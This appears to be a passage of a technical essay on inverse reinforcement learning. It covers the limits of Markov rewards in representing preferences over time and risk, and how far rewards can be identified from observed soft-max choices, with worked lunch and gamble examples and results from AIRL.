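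The fixed reward correctly identifies the cliff walker's best plan, which is to go down immediately. Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have a best policy, and any constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function makes the same policy optimal and gives it the correct values. An observer who sees only ideal behaviour can therefore fit a fixed reward perfectly and still rank the other plans backwards. If someone later fences off the edge and asks which path the walker would prefer to be on, the fitted model may rank the middle path above the high one.

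| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number for each whole history | Von Neumann and Morgenstern |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) u(h), with m(t) above 0 | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | Bowling and colleagues |
| The same, with one γ for all steps | r(t) + γ u(h) | Bowling and colleagues |
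| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh |

In these theorems, a step includes an action. A reward that depends only on the state can represent the person's preferences only if the person is also indifferent between histories that go through the same states by different actions.

### A two-day gamble

A person with the square-root utility now chooses between two gambles, each decided by a fair coin:

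- Gamble A pays $0 on both days or $100 on both days.
- Gamble B pays $0 and then $100, or $100 and then $0.

With any fixed reward r on daily pay and any constant discount γ, the expected return of A is

½[r(0) + γ r(0)] + ½[r(100) + γ r(100)] = ½(1 + γ)[r(0) + r(100)]

The expected return of B is ½[r(0) + γ r(100)] + ½[r(100) + γ r(0)], which equals that of A. Both gambles give an even chance of each payment on each day, and the expected sum of rewards depends only on those chances, so the person must be indifferent between the gambles.

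But this person strongly prefers B. Gamble A gives an even chance of $0 or $200 in total, so its expected utility is ½√0 + ½√200 ≈ 7.07. Gamble B guarantees $100 in total and only the day is uncertain, so its expected utility is √100 = 10. The person's preferences satisfy all four vNM axioms and reflect ordinary risk aversion about total income.

Letting the reward change from day to day doesn't help. If r₁ applies on the first day and r₂ on the second, both gambles are worth half of r₁(0) + r₁(100) + r₂(0) + r₂(100). The failure comes from adding up separate rewards for the two days, not from assuming that the reward stays the same over time.

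A discount that depends on the pay can give the right utilities for two days, but not for three. Suppose r(0) = 0 and r(100) = 10, and the discount is 1 after a day without pay and 0.414 after a day with pay. Two payments of $100 are worth 10 + 0.414 × 10 = 14.14, which matches the person's utility of √200, and every other two-day history also gets the right utility. But three payments are worth 10 + 0.414 × 14.14 = 15.86, while the person's utility for $300 is 17.32.

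The model fails at three days because the person is not memoryless. Suppose that after the first day they can have either a guaranteed $100 over the next two days or a 60 percent chance of $200 and otherwise nothing. If they earned nothing on the first day, the guaranteed payment is worth 10 and the gamble 8.49, so they take the guarantee. If they earned $100, the guarantee is worth 14.14 and the gamble 14.39, so they gamble. The running total explains both choices, so adding it to the state repairs the model.

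### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Computer scientists have asked a similar question from a designer's point of view. If there is something I want a machine to do, can I always write a reward that leads it to do that? Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to specify what a designer wants:

- A set of acceptable policies, all of which should have a higher expected return than any other policy.
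- A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- A ranking of histories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, and a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that each includes cases that no Markov reward can capture. If a person's preferences are one of these cases, an observer can't infer a Markov reward that represents them.

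The two bars can also provide an example of the third kind. Suppose that over two days a person prefers having one lunch at each bar, in either order, to having both at the same bar. Preferring noodles then salad to noodles then noodles requires r(N) + γ r(S) > r(N) + γ r(N), so r(S) must be higher than r(N). Preferring salad then noodles to salad then salad requires r(N) to be higher than r(S), so no reward can satisfy both preferences. Unlike the preferences of the person with the square-root utility, these can't be represented by a sum of fixed rewards even when every outcome is certain.

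For sets of policies, Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid task, "always move the same direction", where any direction is fine as long as it never changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why a Markov reward can't capture this. If always going north and always going east are both optimal wherever one starts, then north and east both have the highest action value in every square. A policy that goes north in some squares and east in others is therefore optimal too. Similarly, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes this mix optimal also makes always playing rock optimal.

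We can check whether any reward represents a particular set of preferences between policies. For each policy, we calculate how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is found by multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results, so a preference for one policy over another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues use linear programming to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that there are none, and the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

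"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" uses this method to estimate how often a reward can express a random task, defined as a set of acceptable policies. Its standard environment has four states and three actions, which gives 81 deterministic policies. The experiments tested 200 random sets per setting and varied six features, including the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by a reward that made the acceptable policies equally good and better than all the rest. More sets could be expressed when the acceptable policies did not have to be equally good. Fewer could be expressed as the acceptable policies became less alike.

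This shows that the counterexamples are not isolated cases, but we can't infer from it how often a sum of fixed rewards fails to represent people's preferences, because people don't choose what they want by drawing policies at random. Bowling and colleagues also object to some of the counterexamples. In one, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another, though they differ only in a state that the machine never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so it is hard to see why a person would accept only one.

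Another of Abel and colleagues' theorems is more worrying for IRL. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. An observer could then find a reward that fits perfectly in each environment, but neither reward would work in the other.

### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate study types of task that people might care about, and find that Markov rewards can't express most tasks with several objectives or most tasks that involve an attitude to risk. If someone always trades a dollar against the same amount of pleasure, we can add the two together in one reward. But a Markov reward generally can't express other ways of combining objectives, such as getting as much of one thing as possible subject to a limit on another.

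Bowling and colleagues show that a limit of this kind can violate the vNM axioms themselves. In a version of their example with lunches, a week of noodles gives 1 unit of pleasure and puts the person 1 unit over budget. A week of salad gives no pleasure and leaves them 1 unit under budget. The person wants as much pleasure as possible while staying within budget on average.

The person prefers a coin toss between a week of noodles and a week of salad to a certain week of noodles, because only the coin toss stays within budget on average. If each option is then mixed half and half with a week of salad, the coin toss becomes a one-in-four chance of noodles and the certain noodle week becomes a one-in-two chance. Both are now within budget on average, so the person prefers the one-in-two chance, which gives more pleasure. Mixing the same salad week into both options has reversed their preference,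 which violates independence.

No vNM utility function represents this person's preferences, so adding memory to the state and looking for a more complicated reward won't find one. Their choice also depends on things that might have happened but didn't. Once the coin lands on noodles, they are over budget, and they can justify the noodles only by pointing to the salad they would have had otherwise. Bowling and colleagues find this harder to defend than a violation of independence alone. That may be a reason to doubt that anyone's considered preferences work this way, although plenty of people do keep to a budget on average.

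A cautious person with the square-root utility satisfies the vNM axioms and fails only the conditions about time. A person who values a high average return but penalizes variance will usually violate independence as well. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, they prefer 0 for certain to a coin toss between 0 and 1, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. But if we give each option a 50% chance of being replaced by a certain 1, the first scores −0.25 and the second scores 0.19, so they now prefer the second. Observing that someone is cautious therefore isn't enough to tell which conditions their preferences violate.

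Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and concludes that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. It also points out that many methods for learning rewards assume the objective is Markovian.

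### Learning a person's attitude to risk

One fairly modest extension is to keep the sum of rewards but put a utility function on top of it. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model a person who chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

over a fixed number of steps, H. The rewards describe the task and the increasing function U describes the person's attitude to risk. If U is a straight line, this is the ordinary model. If U curves downwards, like the square root, the person is risk-averse, and if it curves upwards they seek risk. The two-day gamble is a case where each reward is the day's pay and U is the square root.

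In this model, the best action can depend on the reward collected so far. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing, but to be more willing to gamble if they already have €1,000. A standard IRL method would treat these as two inconsistent choices in the same state.

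#### What behaviour reveals about U

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer already knows the rewards and needs to find only U. This is reasonable when the rewards are sums of money, but much less so when they are lunches. They leave open the harder problem of learning the rewards and U together.

Even when the rewards are known, watching someone in a single environment usually leaves many functions possible. In the two-day case, let U(0) = 0 and U(200) = 1. If the person chooses B over A, we learn only that U(100) is at least 0.5. It could be 0.707, as with the square root, or 0.55. Suppose the person is then offered $100 for certain or a 60 percent chance of $200. They will take the $100 if U(100) is 0.707 but the gamble if it is 0.55, so the observer can't predict their choice, even though only the probability has changed.

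Lazzati and Metelli prove several general results of this kind. Two functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well in one environment may have no optimal policy in common after the transition probabilities or the rewards change. A machine can imitate the person almost perfectly as measured by one of these functions, but much less well as measured by the other. The functions can also give considerably different estimates of how good a given policy is for the person.

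Observing the person in more environments helps identify U. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U is identified if the observer knows all the person's optimal deterministic policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody could collect all that data, but in principle the person's behavior fully determines U. In practice, an observer could vary the odds until the person's choice switches, which is how one measures a vNM utility directly.

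Lazzati and Metelli offer two algorithms for finite data. One takes a candidate for U and estimates how much expected utility the person lost by acting as they did instead of optimally. If the loss is small enough in all the environments, the candidate is compatible with the behaviour. The other starts with some function and adjusts it step by step until it is compatible. Neither can identify which of the compatible functions is the person's own.

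#### An experiment with 15 people

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small MDP with five steps and rewards in money. The participants knew all the rewards and probabilities, and said which action they would take in each state and at each step, given how much they had collected so far. For 10 of the 15, the choice of action depended on the amount collected.

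This counts against the assumption that a person's choice depends only on the current state and the step they have reached. It is weaker evidence for this particular model, because people could respond to a running total for other reasons, such as having a target in mind or being more willing to risk money they have just won. The participants were a small group of colleagues who described their choices, and asking for a separate answer for each total may have suggested that the total ought to matter. The result is still a useful warning, because standard IRL would have misdescribed two thirds of the participants even in a very simple setting with five steps and monetary rewards.

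### Why noisy choices don't measure attitudes to risk

The soft-max choice rule turns the frequency of someone's choices into differences in value. These look like the differences on a vNM scale, so the rule might seem to remove the need for gambles. Suppose a person picks noodles over soup 88 times out of 100 and soup over salad 73 times out of 100. The logarithms of the odds are about 2 and 1, so the fitted values are 0 for salad, 1 for soup and 3 for noodles, in units of σ, which puts soup a third of the way from salad to noodles.

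On a vNM scale, this would mean the person is indifferent between soup for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of noodles and a two-in-three chance of salad. But they have never chosen a gamble. We know only that they choose noodles over soup more consistently than soup over salad, which doesn't determine how much risk they would take to get noodles. They could choose this way and still refuse to swap a guaranteed soup for a gamble between noodles and salad unless the chance of noodles was at least 70 percent.

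Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the outcome of every action is certain, the choice of U doesn't affect which policies are optimal. A person who always chooses optimally in such an environment therefore reveals nothing about their attitude to risk. If they make random errors, the frequencies of their choices contain extra information, but what it means depends on where the errors come from. If the randomness acts on the return, the frequencies measure differences in return and still give no information about U. If it acts on U, and σ is the same for every pair of options, they measure differences in utility. We can't determine which of these is right from choices between options whose outcomes are certain.

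When the data do involve chance, the usual model assumes that the person is neutral towards risk in the return, because it defines action values as expected returns. If the person is not neutral, this assumption will distort the estimated rewards. If Zurcher had been especially afraid of a run of expensive months, he might have replaced engines early, and Rust's model could have fitted this by overestimating the cost of running high-mileage engines. The estimates would be a vNM scale only if the model were right about his attitude to risk, and an observer would need to see him choose among other gambles to check that.

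### Questions to ask before fitting a fixed reward

An observer can put most of these conditions to a person as direct questions, or look for signs of them in a dataset.

- Does the past change how the person ranks what comes next? Compare their choices in the same state after different histories. Suppose someone at the noodle bar takes the noodle door on 45 of 50 visits when they had salad the day before, but on only 35 of 50 when they had noodles. The gap of 20 percentage points is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. It could still come from something the observer can't see, such as a cold that lasts for several days, so it helps to ask the person as well.
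- Do they care how good and bad days go together? Offer a coin toss between two good days and two bad days, and another between good-then-bad and bad-then-good. Under the soft-max rule, any fixed reward with a constant discount predicts that they will choose each about half the time. Someone who chooses the second 90 times out of 100 is evidence against all such rewards at once.
- Do they care equally about the future after every step? Find the smallest improvement in tomorrow's lunch that would make up for a worse lunch the day after, and then ask how large a sacrifice today they would make for tomorrow's improvement. If the second answer depends on what they did today, the discount has to vary.
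- Do they care about what they do as well as where they end up? If someone would pay to reach the same bar by a different door, the reward has to include the action.
- Is there a limit that they won't trade against anything else? If so, ask whether it applies to every history or only on average. A limit on the average can violate independence, and then there is no vNM utility function to find.
- Does the data contain any real gambles, with odds that the person knew? If every action had a certain outcome, the observer can't learn the person's attitude to risk from it without assuming how their errors arise. A few choices with varied odds would tell the observer more about this than thousands of further choices between certain outcomes.

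## Working back from observed choices to a reward

Even if someone passes all of these checks, so that a sum of fixed rewards represents their preferences, an observer still has to find out what the rewards are. Under the soft-max rule, the observer can work out the differences between action values from how often the person takes each action, but only for actions in the same state. Each action value also combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the choices alone don't show how much comes from each. To separate the two, the observer has to assume something about the reward or find another kind of data.

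### What the observer sees

The person in the lunch example always took the better door. Suppose they now follow the soft-max rule with σ = 1. As before, a noodle lunch is worth 1, a salad lunch is worth 0 and γ is 0.9. The noodle door is on the left and the salad door is on the right.

For someone who chooses this way, the state value is a little higher than the largest action value:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), summing over the available actions a

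Rawat and Rust show in deriving this formula that the person gains a little by acting on influences the observer can't see. In the example, V(N) is 13.41 and V(S) is 12.41. The difference is still 1, so the left door's action value is 0.9 higher at both bars, and the person chooses that door 71 percent of the time.

An observer who watches for long enough can learn the 71 percent, and therefore the gap of 0.9. They can't learn the action values themselves, because adding 5 to the values of both doors at the noodle bar wouldn't change the odds there. They also can't tell whether the person likes noodles or just likes going left.

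### Every reward that fits

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch worked out exactly which rewards fit a soft-max policy in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The derivation is short. If we take the logarithm of the soft-max rule and use the formula for V, we get

σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Writing out Q(s,a) and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) + V(s)

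If the observer knows π, p, γ and σ, only V is missing, and Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of V gives a reward that produces π. To see why, we can replace V(s) in the formula with any number v(s) for each state. Under the resulting reward, the current reward plus the discounted v of the next state is σ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for the state value gives v(s) + σ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the soft-max version of Bellman's equation. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the state value for the new reward, and the soft-max rule gives back π.

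Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers in each state, because the probabilities sum to 1. This leaves n free numbers, one for each state. In the lunch example, there are four rewards, two observed probabilities and two free numbers, v(N) and v(S).

The simplest choice is to set v to 0 everywhere. The reward is then log π(a|s), which is −0.34 for the left door and −1.24 for the right door at both bars. This reward describes a person who doesn't care where they eat but likes going left. Cao and colleagues point out that some maximum entropy methods implicitly set v to 0, which amounts to treating the person as short-sighted.

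We could also set v(N) to 0 and v(S) to 10. The person then values being at the salad bar much more, but the reward for the right door is 9.9 lower than for the left, so they still usually end up with noodles. This explanation is strange, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour.

All of this assumes that the person sometimes takes every action. If they always went left, the observer would learn only that the left door has the higher action value, and even more rewards would fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that changing the rewards for actions the person never takes doesn't affect the fit either.

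### Potential shaping

The free numbers correspond to a way of changing rewards that computer scientists already knew about. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that we can choose any function Φ of states and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing which policies are optimal. This is called potential shaping, and designers use it to help machines learn faster. Any two rewards that fit the same soft-max policy in the same environment differ by a term of this form, averaged over the possible next states.

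Shaping adds rewards and penalties that largely cancel over time. Suppose Φ is 10 at the salad bar and 0 at the noodle bar. A person who goes to the salad bar gains 9 today and loses 10 when they leave tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 10 tomorrow is equivalent to losing 9 today, so the two cancel. Over a whole history, every Φ term cancels except the one for the starting state, which the person can't change.

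Shaping works in any environment, as long as we recalculate the shaping term from where each action leads in that environment. But an observer who fits a reward r(s,a) ties the shaping term to the action itself. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a reward can give the wrong behaviour if the transitions change.

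### Swapping the doors

If a builder swaps what lies behind the doors, as in the earlier example, and the person knows this, the three rewards make very different predictions.

| Reward | Noodle bar: left, right | Salad bar: left, right | Goes left before the swap | Goes left after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 71% | 29% |
| log π, with v = 0 | −0.34, −1.24 | −0.34, −1.24 | 71% | 71% |
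| With v(N) = 0 and v(S) = 10 | −0.34, −10.24 | 9.66, −0.24 | 71% | Over 99.99% |

The person's own reward correctly predicts that they will follow the noodles to the other door. Using log π as the reward predicts no better than copying the old policy. The third reward predicts that they will eat salad almost every day. Its −10.24 for the right door at the noodle bar still includes −9 for arriving at the salad bar, even though that door no longer leads there.

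If d stands for v(N) − v(S), the left door's lead after the swap is 0.9 − 1.8d, and an observer can make this any number by choosing d. So for any prediction about what happens after the swap, other than complete certainty, some reward yields that prediction and perfectly fits even unlimited data from before the swap. The main argument for inferring rewards instead of copying policies was that rewards still apply when the environment changes, and this argument fails without some further assumption.

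### Assuming that the reward depends only on the state

The most common further assumption is that the reward is state-based. Both doors at the noodle bar must then have the same reward, so the lead of 0.9 can come only from the discounted difference between the two bars:

0.9 = 0.9 × [v(N) − v(S)]

Therefore v(N) − v(S) is 1. Substituting this into the reward formula gives r(N) − r(S) = 1, which is correct. The observer still can't tell whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect any choice in this endless series of lunches. The answer depends on knowing γ. If the observer wrongly assumed 0.5, the estimated difference would be 1.8.

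The salad bar provides a second equation for the same unknown, so the observer can also test the assumption. If the person went left 71 percent of the time at the noodle bar but 85 percent at the salad bar, the first equation would give a difference of 1 and the second about 1.9, and no state-based reward would fit both. For example, the choices of a person who likes variety would fail this test.

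Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues is the general version. Choose one action a₀ for comparison. A state-based reward fits the policy if and only if there are numbers v(s) for which

σ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [p(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′)

for every state s and action a. There are usually many more equations than unknowns, so many policies will fail. If a policy fails only slightly, Cao and colleagues suggest using the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

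A person can pass this test without having a state-based reward. Someone who just likes going left, with log π as their real reward, behaves exactly like the noodle lover and passes too. The observer would then wrongly credit them with a taste for noodles. So the test can show that a state-based reward is wrong, but the observer needs some other reason to believe it is right.

#### When a state-based reward can be found

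Even if the reward is state-based, the observer can't always find it. Suppose a person alternates between lunch and dinner, choosing noodles or salad for lunch and soup or curry for dinner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward for both lunches and subtract 10 from the reward for both dinners without changing which choices are best. The changes cancel from any lunch onward, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and they lower the total discounted reward from any dinner onward by 10, whatever the person chooses. The observer can therefore learn how much the person prefers noodles to salad and soup to curry, but not how much they like lunches compared with dinners.

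Corollary 4 of the same paper shows that, in general, the observer can recover a state-based reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the person could reach either of them in one step from some state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The two bars are linked because both are one step from the noodle bar. Noodles and soup are not linked, because there is no meal after which the person could have either a lunch or a dinner.

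This result applies when the outcome of every action is certain, or when the person has enough different actions to vary the odds of each next state independently. If neither is true, links aren't enough to work out the reward. Suppose each bar had a single door that led to a random bar. The two bars would still be linked, but the person would never make a choice, so the observer would learn nothing.

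### A known last day

Assuming that the reward is time-invariant, even if it depends on the action, can also help when the person knows that the series will end. It doesn't help in the endless series of lunches, where the reward was already time-invariant and two numbers were still free.

Suppose the person is visiting town for a fixed number of days, and nothing after the last lunch depends on which door they use. On the last day they choose each door half the time, so the observer can conclude that the two doors have the same reward. On the day before, the person goes left 71 percent of the time. Because the doors have the same reward, the lead of 0.9 must come from the last lunch, and the noodle bar must be worth 1 more than the salad bar. The observer has recovered the whole reward up to a constant, without assuming in advance that it was state-based.

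This argument assumes that the reward is the same on both days. If the reward could depend on the date, the choices would fit equally well with a person who doesn't care where they eat but likes going left on every day except the last. Cao and colleagues show that, in general, a date-dependent reward leaves one number undetermined for every state and date. A three-day visit would leave six undetermined, even after watching thousands of identical visits.

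Theorem 4 gives two conditions that together are enough for the observer to recover a time-invariant reward up to a constant. The observer also has to know what each final state is worth to the person.

- Every state must be reachable from the starting state by the last decision, in exactly the number of steps available.
- The person's possible courses of action must differ enough in how much time they spend in each state. With n states, there must be n courses of action whose discounted times are linearly independent, which means that we can't get any of them by adding up multiples of the others.

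Two days are enough in the lunch example, because a person who starts at the noodle bar can have either noodles twice or noodles and then salad. An example that alternated between lunches and dinners would fail the first condition, because the person would always be at the same kind of meal after a given number of steps.

A longer visit lets the observer test time-invariance. Suppose the person values a farewell noodle lunch at 2 instead of 1. They would go left 86 percent of the time on the second-to-last day but 71 percent of the time on earlier days. A time-invariant reward that fitted the last two days would predict 86 percent on the earlier days too, so the observer could reject it.

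The observer needs data from many visits, because each visit has only one last day. The method also relies on the person knowing when the visit will end. If they thought they might stay another week, their last choices would still partly reflect plans for the future.

### Watching the person in more than one situation

The observer can also wait for the builder to make the swap. The left door's lead is 0.9 before the swap and 0.9 − 1.8d after it, for every reward that fits the earlier data. If the person then goes left 29 percent of the time, the lead is −0.9, so d must be 1. The observer can therefore find d without assuming anything about whether the reward depends on the action.

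Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough to recover the reward up to a constant, provided that they differ enough. The two environments can have different transition probabilities, or the observer can compare two people who have the same reward but different discount factors. For example, a second person with the same reward and γ = 0.25 would go left 56 percent of the time, because the left door would lead by only 0.25. If x is the extra reward for going left, the two people give the equations

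0.9 = x + 0.9d

0.25 = x + 0.25d

The solution is d = 1 and x = 0, so noodles are worth 1 more than salad and the left door has no appeal of its own.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They first fitted a reward to a single policy with γ = 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but they were wrong. The method had been given the exact policy and transition probabilities, so the errors weren't due to a lack of data. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant each time, apart from small numerical errors.

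With real data, the precision of the estimate depends heavily on how different the two situations are. If the observer sees 100 choices by each of the two people above, the standard error of d is about 0.46. If the second person's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.25, the standard error would be about 31, and the estimate would be useless.

The observer also has to assume that the reward is the same in both situations. This is a strong assumption if the situations involve two different people. It is weaker for one person before and after the builder's visit, but it still requires that their tastes haven't changed.

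#### Choosing the situations

An observer who chooses the situations can learn faster. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that a person has the same state-based reward in every task, and that each task adds its own reward, which the observer knows. The person's reward might reflect concern for their health or for the law, while the task might be to fetch coffee or drive to work.

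In this method, the person starts in some state and can either stay there or leave for a reference state with a reward of 0. If they stay, the state's total reward is at least 0, and if they leave, it is at most 0. Suppose the reference state is a salad lunch, and the observer knows that noodles are worth between −1 and 1 to the person by comparison. The observer first offers noodles with no change to the reward, and the person stays. The observer then subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying, and the person still stays, so noodles are worth at least 0.5. If the person leaves when the observer subtracts 0.75 instead, the value is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks narrow it to about 0.002. The observer can search every state at once, so the number of tasks needn't grow with the number of states.

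This method doesn't need the soft-max rule, because the person always chooses optimally. The charges also provide a unit of measurement. If the observer could change the environment but not the rewards, they could find the person's reward only up to scale and shift.

Amin and colleagues also consider the case where the machine can't choose the tasks, which may arrive in any order. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person corrects the policy only if it is bad enough. The machine keeps a set of rewards that are still possible, acts on the one in the middle, and removes roughly half of the set after each mistake. It may never find the person's reward, because the same task might keep coming up. But the number of mistakes has a limit that depends on the number of states and the accuracy required, not on the number of tasks.

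### Knowing the reward for one action

Economists usually deal with the free numbers by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in each state, which machine-learning researchers call an anchor action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the argument, which goes back to a 2002 theorem by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. If the anchor action b has a reward of 0, the formula for the reward becomes

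V(s) = −σ log π(b|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,b) V(s′)

This equation has the same form as the one for the value of always taking the anchor action, with −σ log π(b|s) as the reward. It has exactly one solution, V, from which the observer can calculate the reward for every other action.

For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues, in which a reader can stop reading a serial for good. The reward is 0 for stopping and for everything after it. The equation then reduces to V(s) = −σ log π(stop|s), so we can calculate how much the rest of the serial is worth to readers directly from the share who stop at an episode.

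Suppose 5 percent of readers stop at episode 10 and 20 percent stop at episode 11, and the rest read on. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values are 3.00 at episode 10 and 1.61 at episode 11. The reward for reading episode 10, after subtracting its price, is

log 0.95 − 0.9 × 1.61 + 3.00 ≈ 1.50

econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, from the documentation of a software package, describes a simulated version where readers can also wait, and treats the known value of leaving as part of the model.

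The zero stands for the value of whatever else readers could do with their time and money, which the observer has to assume is the same at every episode. If many readers have exams in June, more of them will stop then, and the observer will conclude that the June episodes were dull.

#### When the anchor is wrong

The choice of anchor doesn't matter for reproducing behaviour, but it can matter a great deal for predicting what happens when the environment changes. The lecture note calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", which is right for reproducing behaviour because any soft-max policy fits some reward with the anchor set to 0. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also points out that the choice doesn't affect the fitted policy, so an arbitrary anchor is fine for someone who just wants a reward compatible with the behaviour.

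If the observer of the lunches sets the reward for the right door to 0 at both bars, the equation gives both bars a value of 12.41 and the left door a reward of 0.9 everywhere. These rewards are log π plus a constant, so the observer will wrongly predict that swapping the doors makes no difference. To predict correctly, the observer needed to know that the right door has a reward of 1 at the noodle bar and 0 at the salad bar, which is most of what they were trying to find out.

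An anchor is therefore useful when the observer has reason to know an action's reward, for example because the action ends the process or has an invoiced price. The lecture note uses engine replacement as the anchor in Rust's bus model and treats its cost as known in advance. In the version described earlier, Rust could estimate that cost because his assumption about running costs left only two unknown numbers.

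Other researchers have extended the method. *Deep PQR* (2020) uses anchor actions to estimate rewards whether or not the observer knows the transition probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that it is enough to know an average of the rewards in each state, and that log π can be used to compare policies without knowing the true reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit, and proves how accurately an observer can estimate it from limited data. However, even an accurate estimate of that reward may not be close to the person's actual reward.

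### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The methods described so far mostly work with a short list of states. Fu and colleagues developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) for problems too large for those methods, such as controlling a simulated robot. AIRL alternates between training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the machine's and training the machine's policy to produce actions that the classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. The classifier contains a function f, which is used as the inferred reward.

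If training succeeds, f equals log π, which is the reward that failed when the doors were swapped. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a state-based reward and h is a shaping term. When σ is 1 and every action has a certain outcome, the formula of Cao and colleagues becomes log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s). So if the true reward is state-based and the states are linked, g must be the true reward and h the state value, each up to a constant. In the lunch example, g would be 1 higher at the noodle bar than at the salad bar. The observer would discard h and use g to predict what the person does after the swap.

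Fu and colleagues also give a more general reason for restricting g to states. If the true reward is state-based, a reward that leads to the right behaviour under all possible transition probabilities must be state-based too.

#### The ant with two disabled legs

They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The demonstrator was a program they had trained to run forwards. After inferring a reward from its behaviour, they shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The old way of running no longer worked, so the ant had to find another way to move.

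With the state-based reward from AIRL, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its back legs. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs. A policy copied from the original demonstrator scored −58.8 and didn't move the ant forwards at all. But an ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so a lot was lost in inferring the reward or training on it.

In a smaller test with 16 states and random transitions, AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the true reward, which led to behaviour only slightly better than random under new transition probabilities.

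The true reward in that smaller test was state-based, which is the case the restriction is designed for. The restriction can also worsen results. When Fu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah in an unchanged environment, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on the action and 891.9 with a state-based one. This may be partly because the true reward for this task depends on the robot's actions, although a state-based reward can also be harder to learn from. When the demonstrator is human, the observer has no true reward to compare with, and a state-based reward that fits the person's choices well may still represent a liking for the left door as a liking for noodles.

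## Deciding what counts as a state

Whether a reward depends only on the state depends on what we count as a state. In the lunch example, a state is the bar where the person is eating today, which is enough to work out where each door leads. People often choose the states of an MDP this way, to predict what will happen next, but such states may leave out something the person cares about. If the person cares about what they ate yesterday, we can add yesterday's lunch to the state, so that the reward depends only on the state. Researchers call this state augmentation. With enough memory in the state, any reward that depends on the past becomes state-based.

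### A person who likes variety

Suppose someone leaves for the other bar 71 percent of the time, whichever bar they are at. As before, σ is 1, γ is 0.9, and each door always leads to the same bar. We can apply the test for a state-based reward from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. At the noodle bar, the salad door's action value is 0.9 higher, so

0.9 = 0.9 × [v(S) − v(N)], which gives v(S) − v(N) = 1

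At the salad bar, the noodle door's action value is 0.9 higher, so

0.9 = 0.9 × [v(N) − v(S)], which gives v(S) − v(N) = −1

These can't both be true, so no reward that depends only on the bars fits this person's choices. The closest fit values the bars equally, which predicts that the person chooses doors at random.

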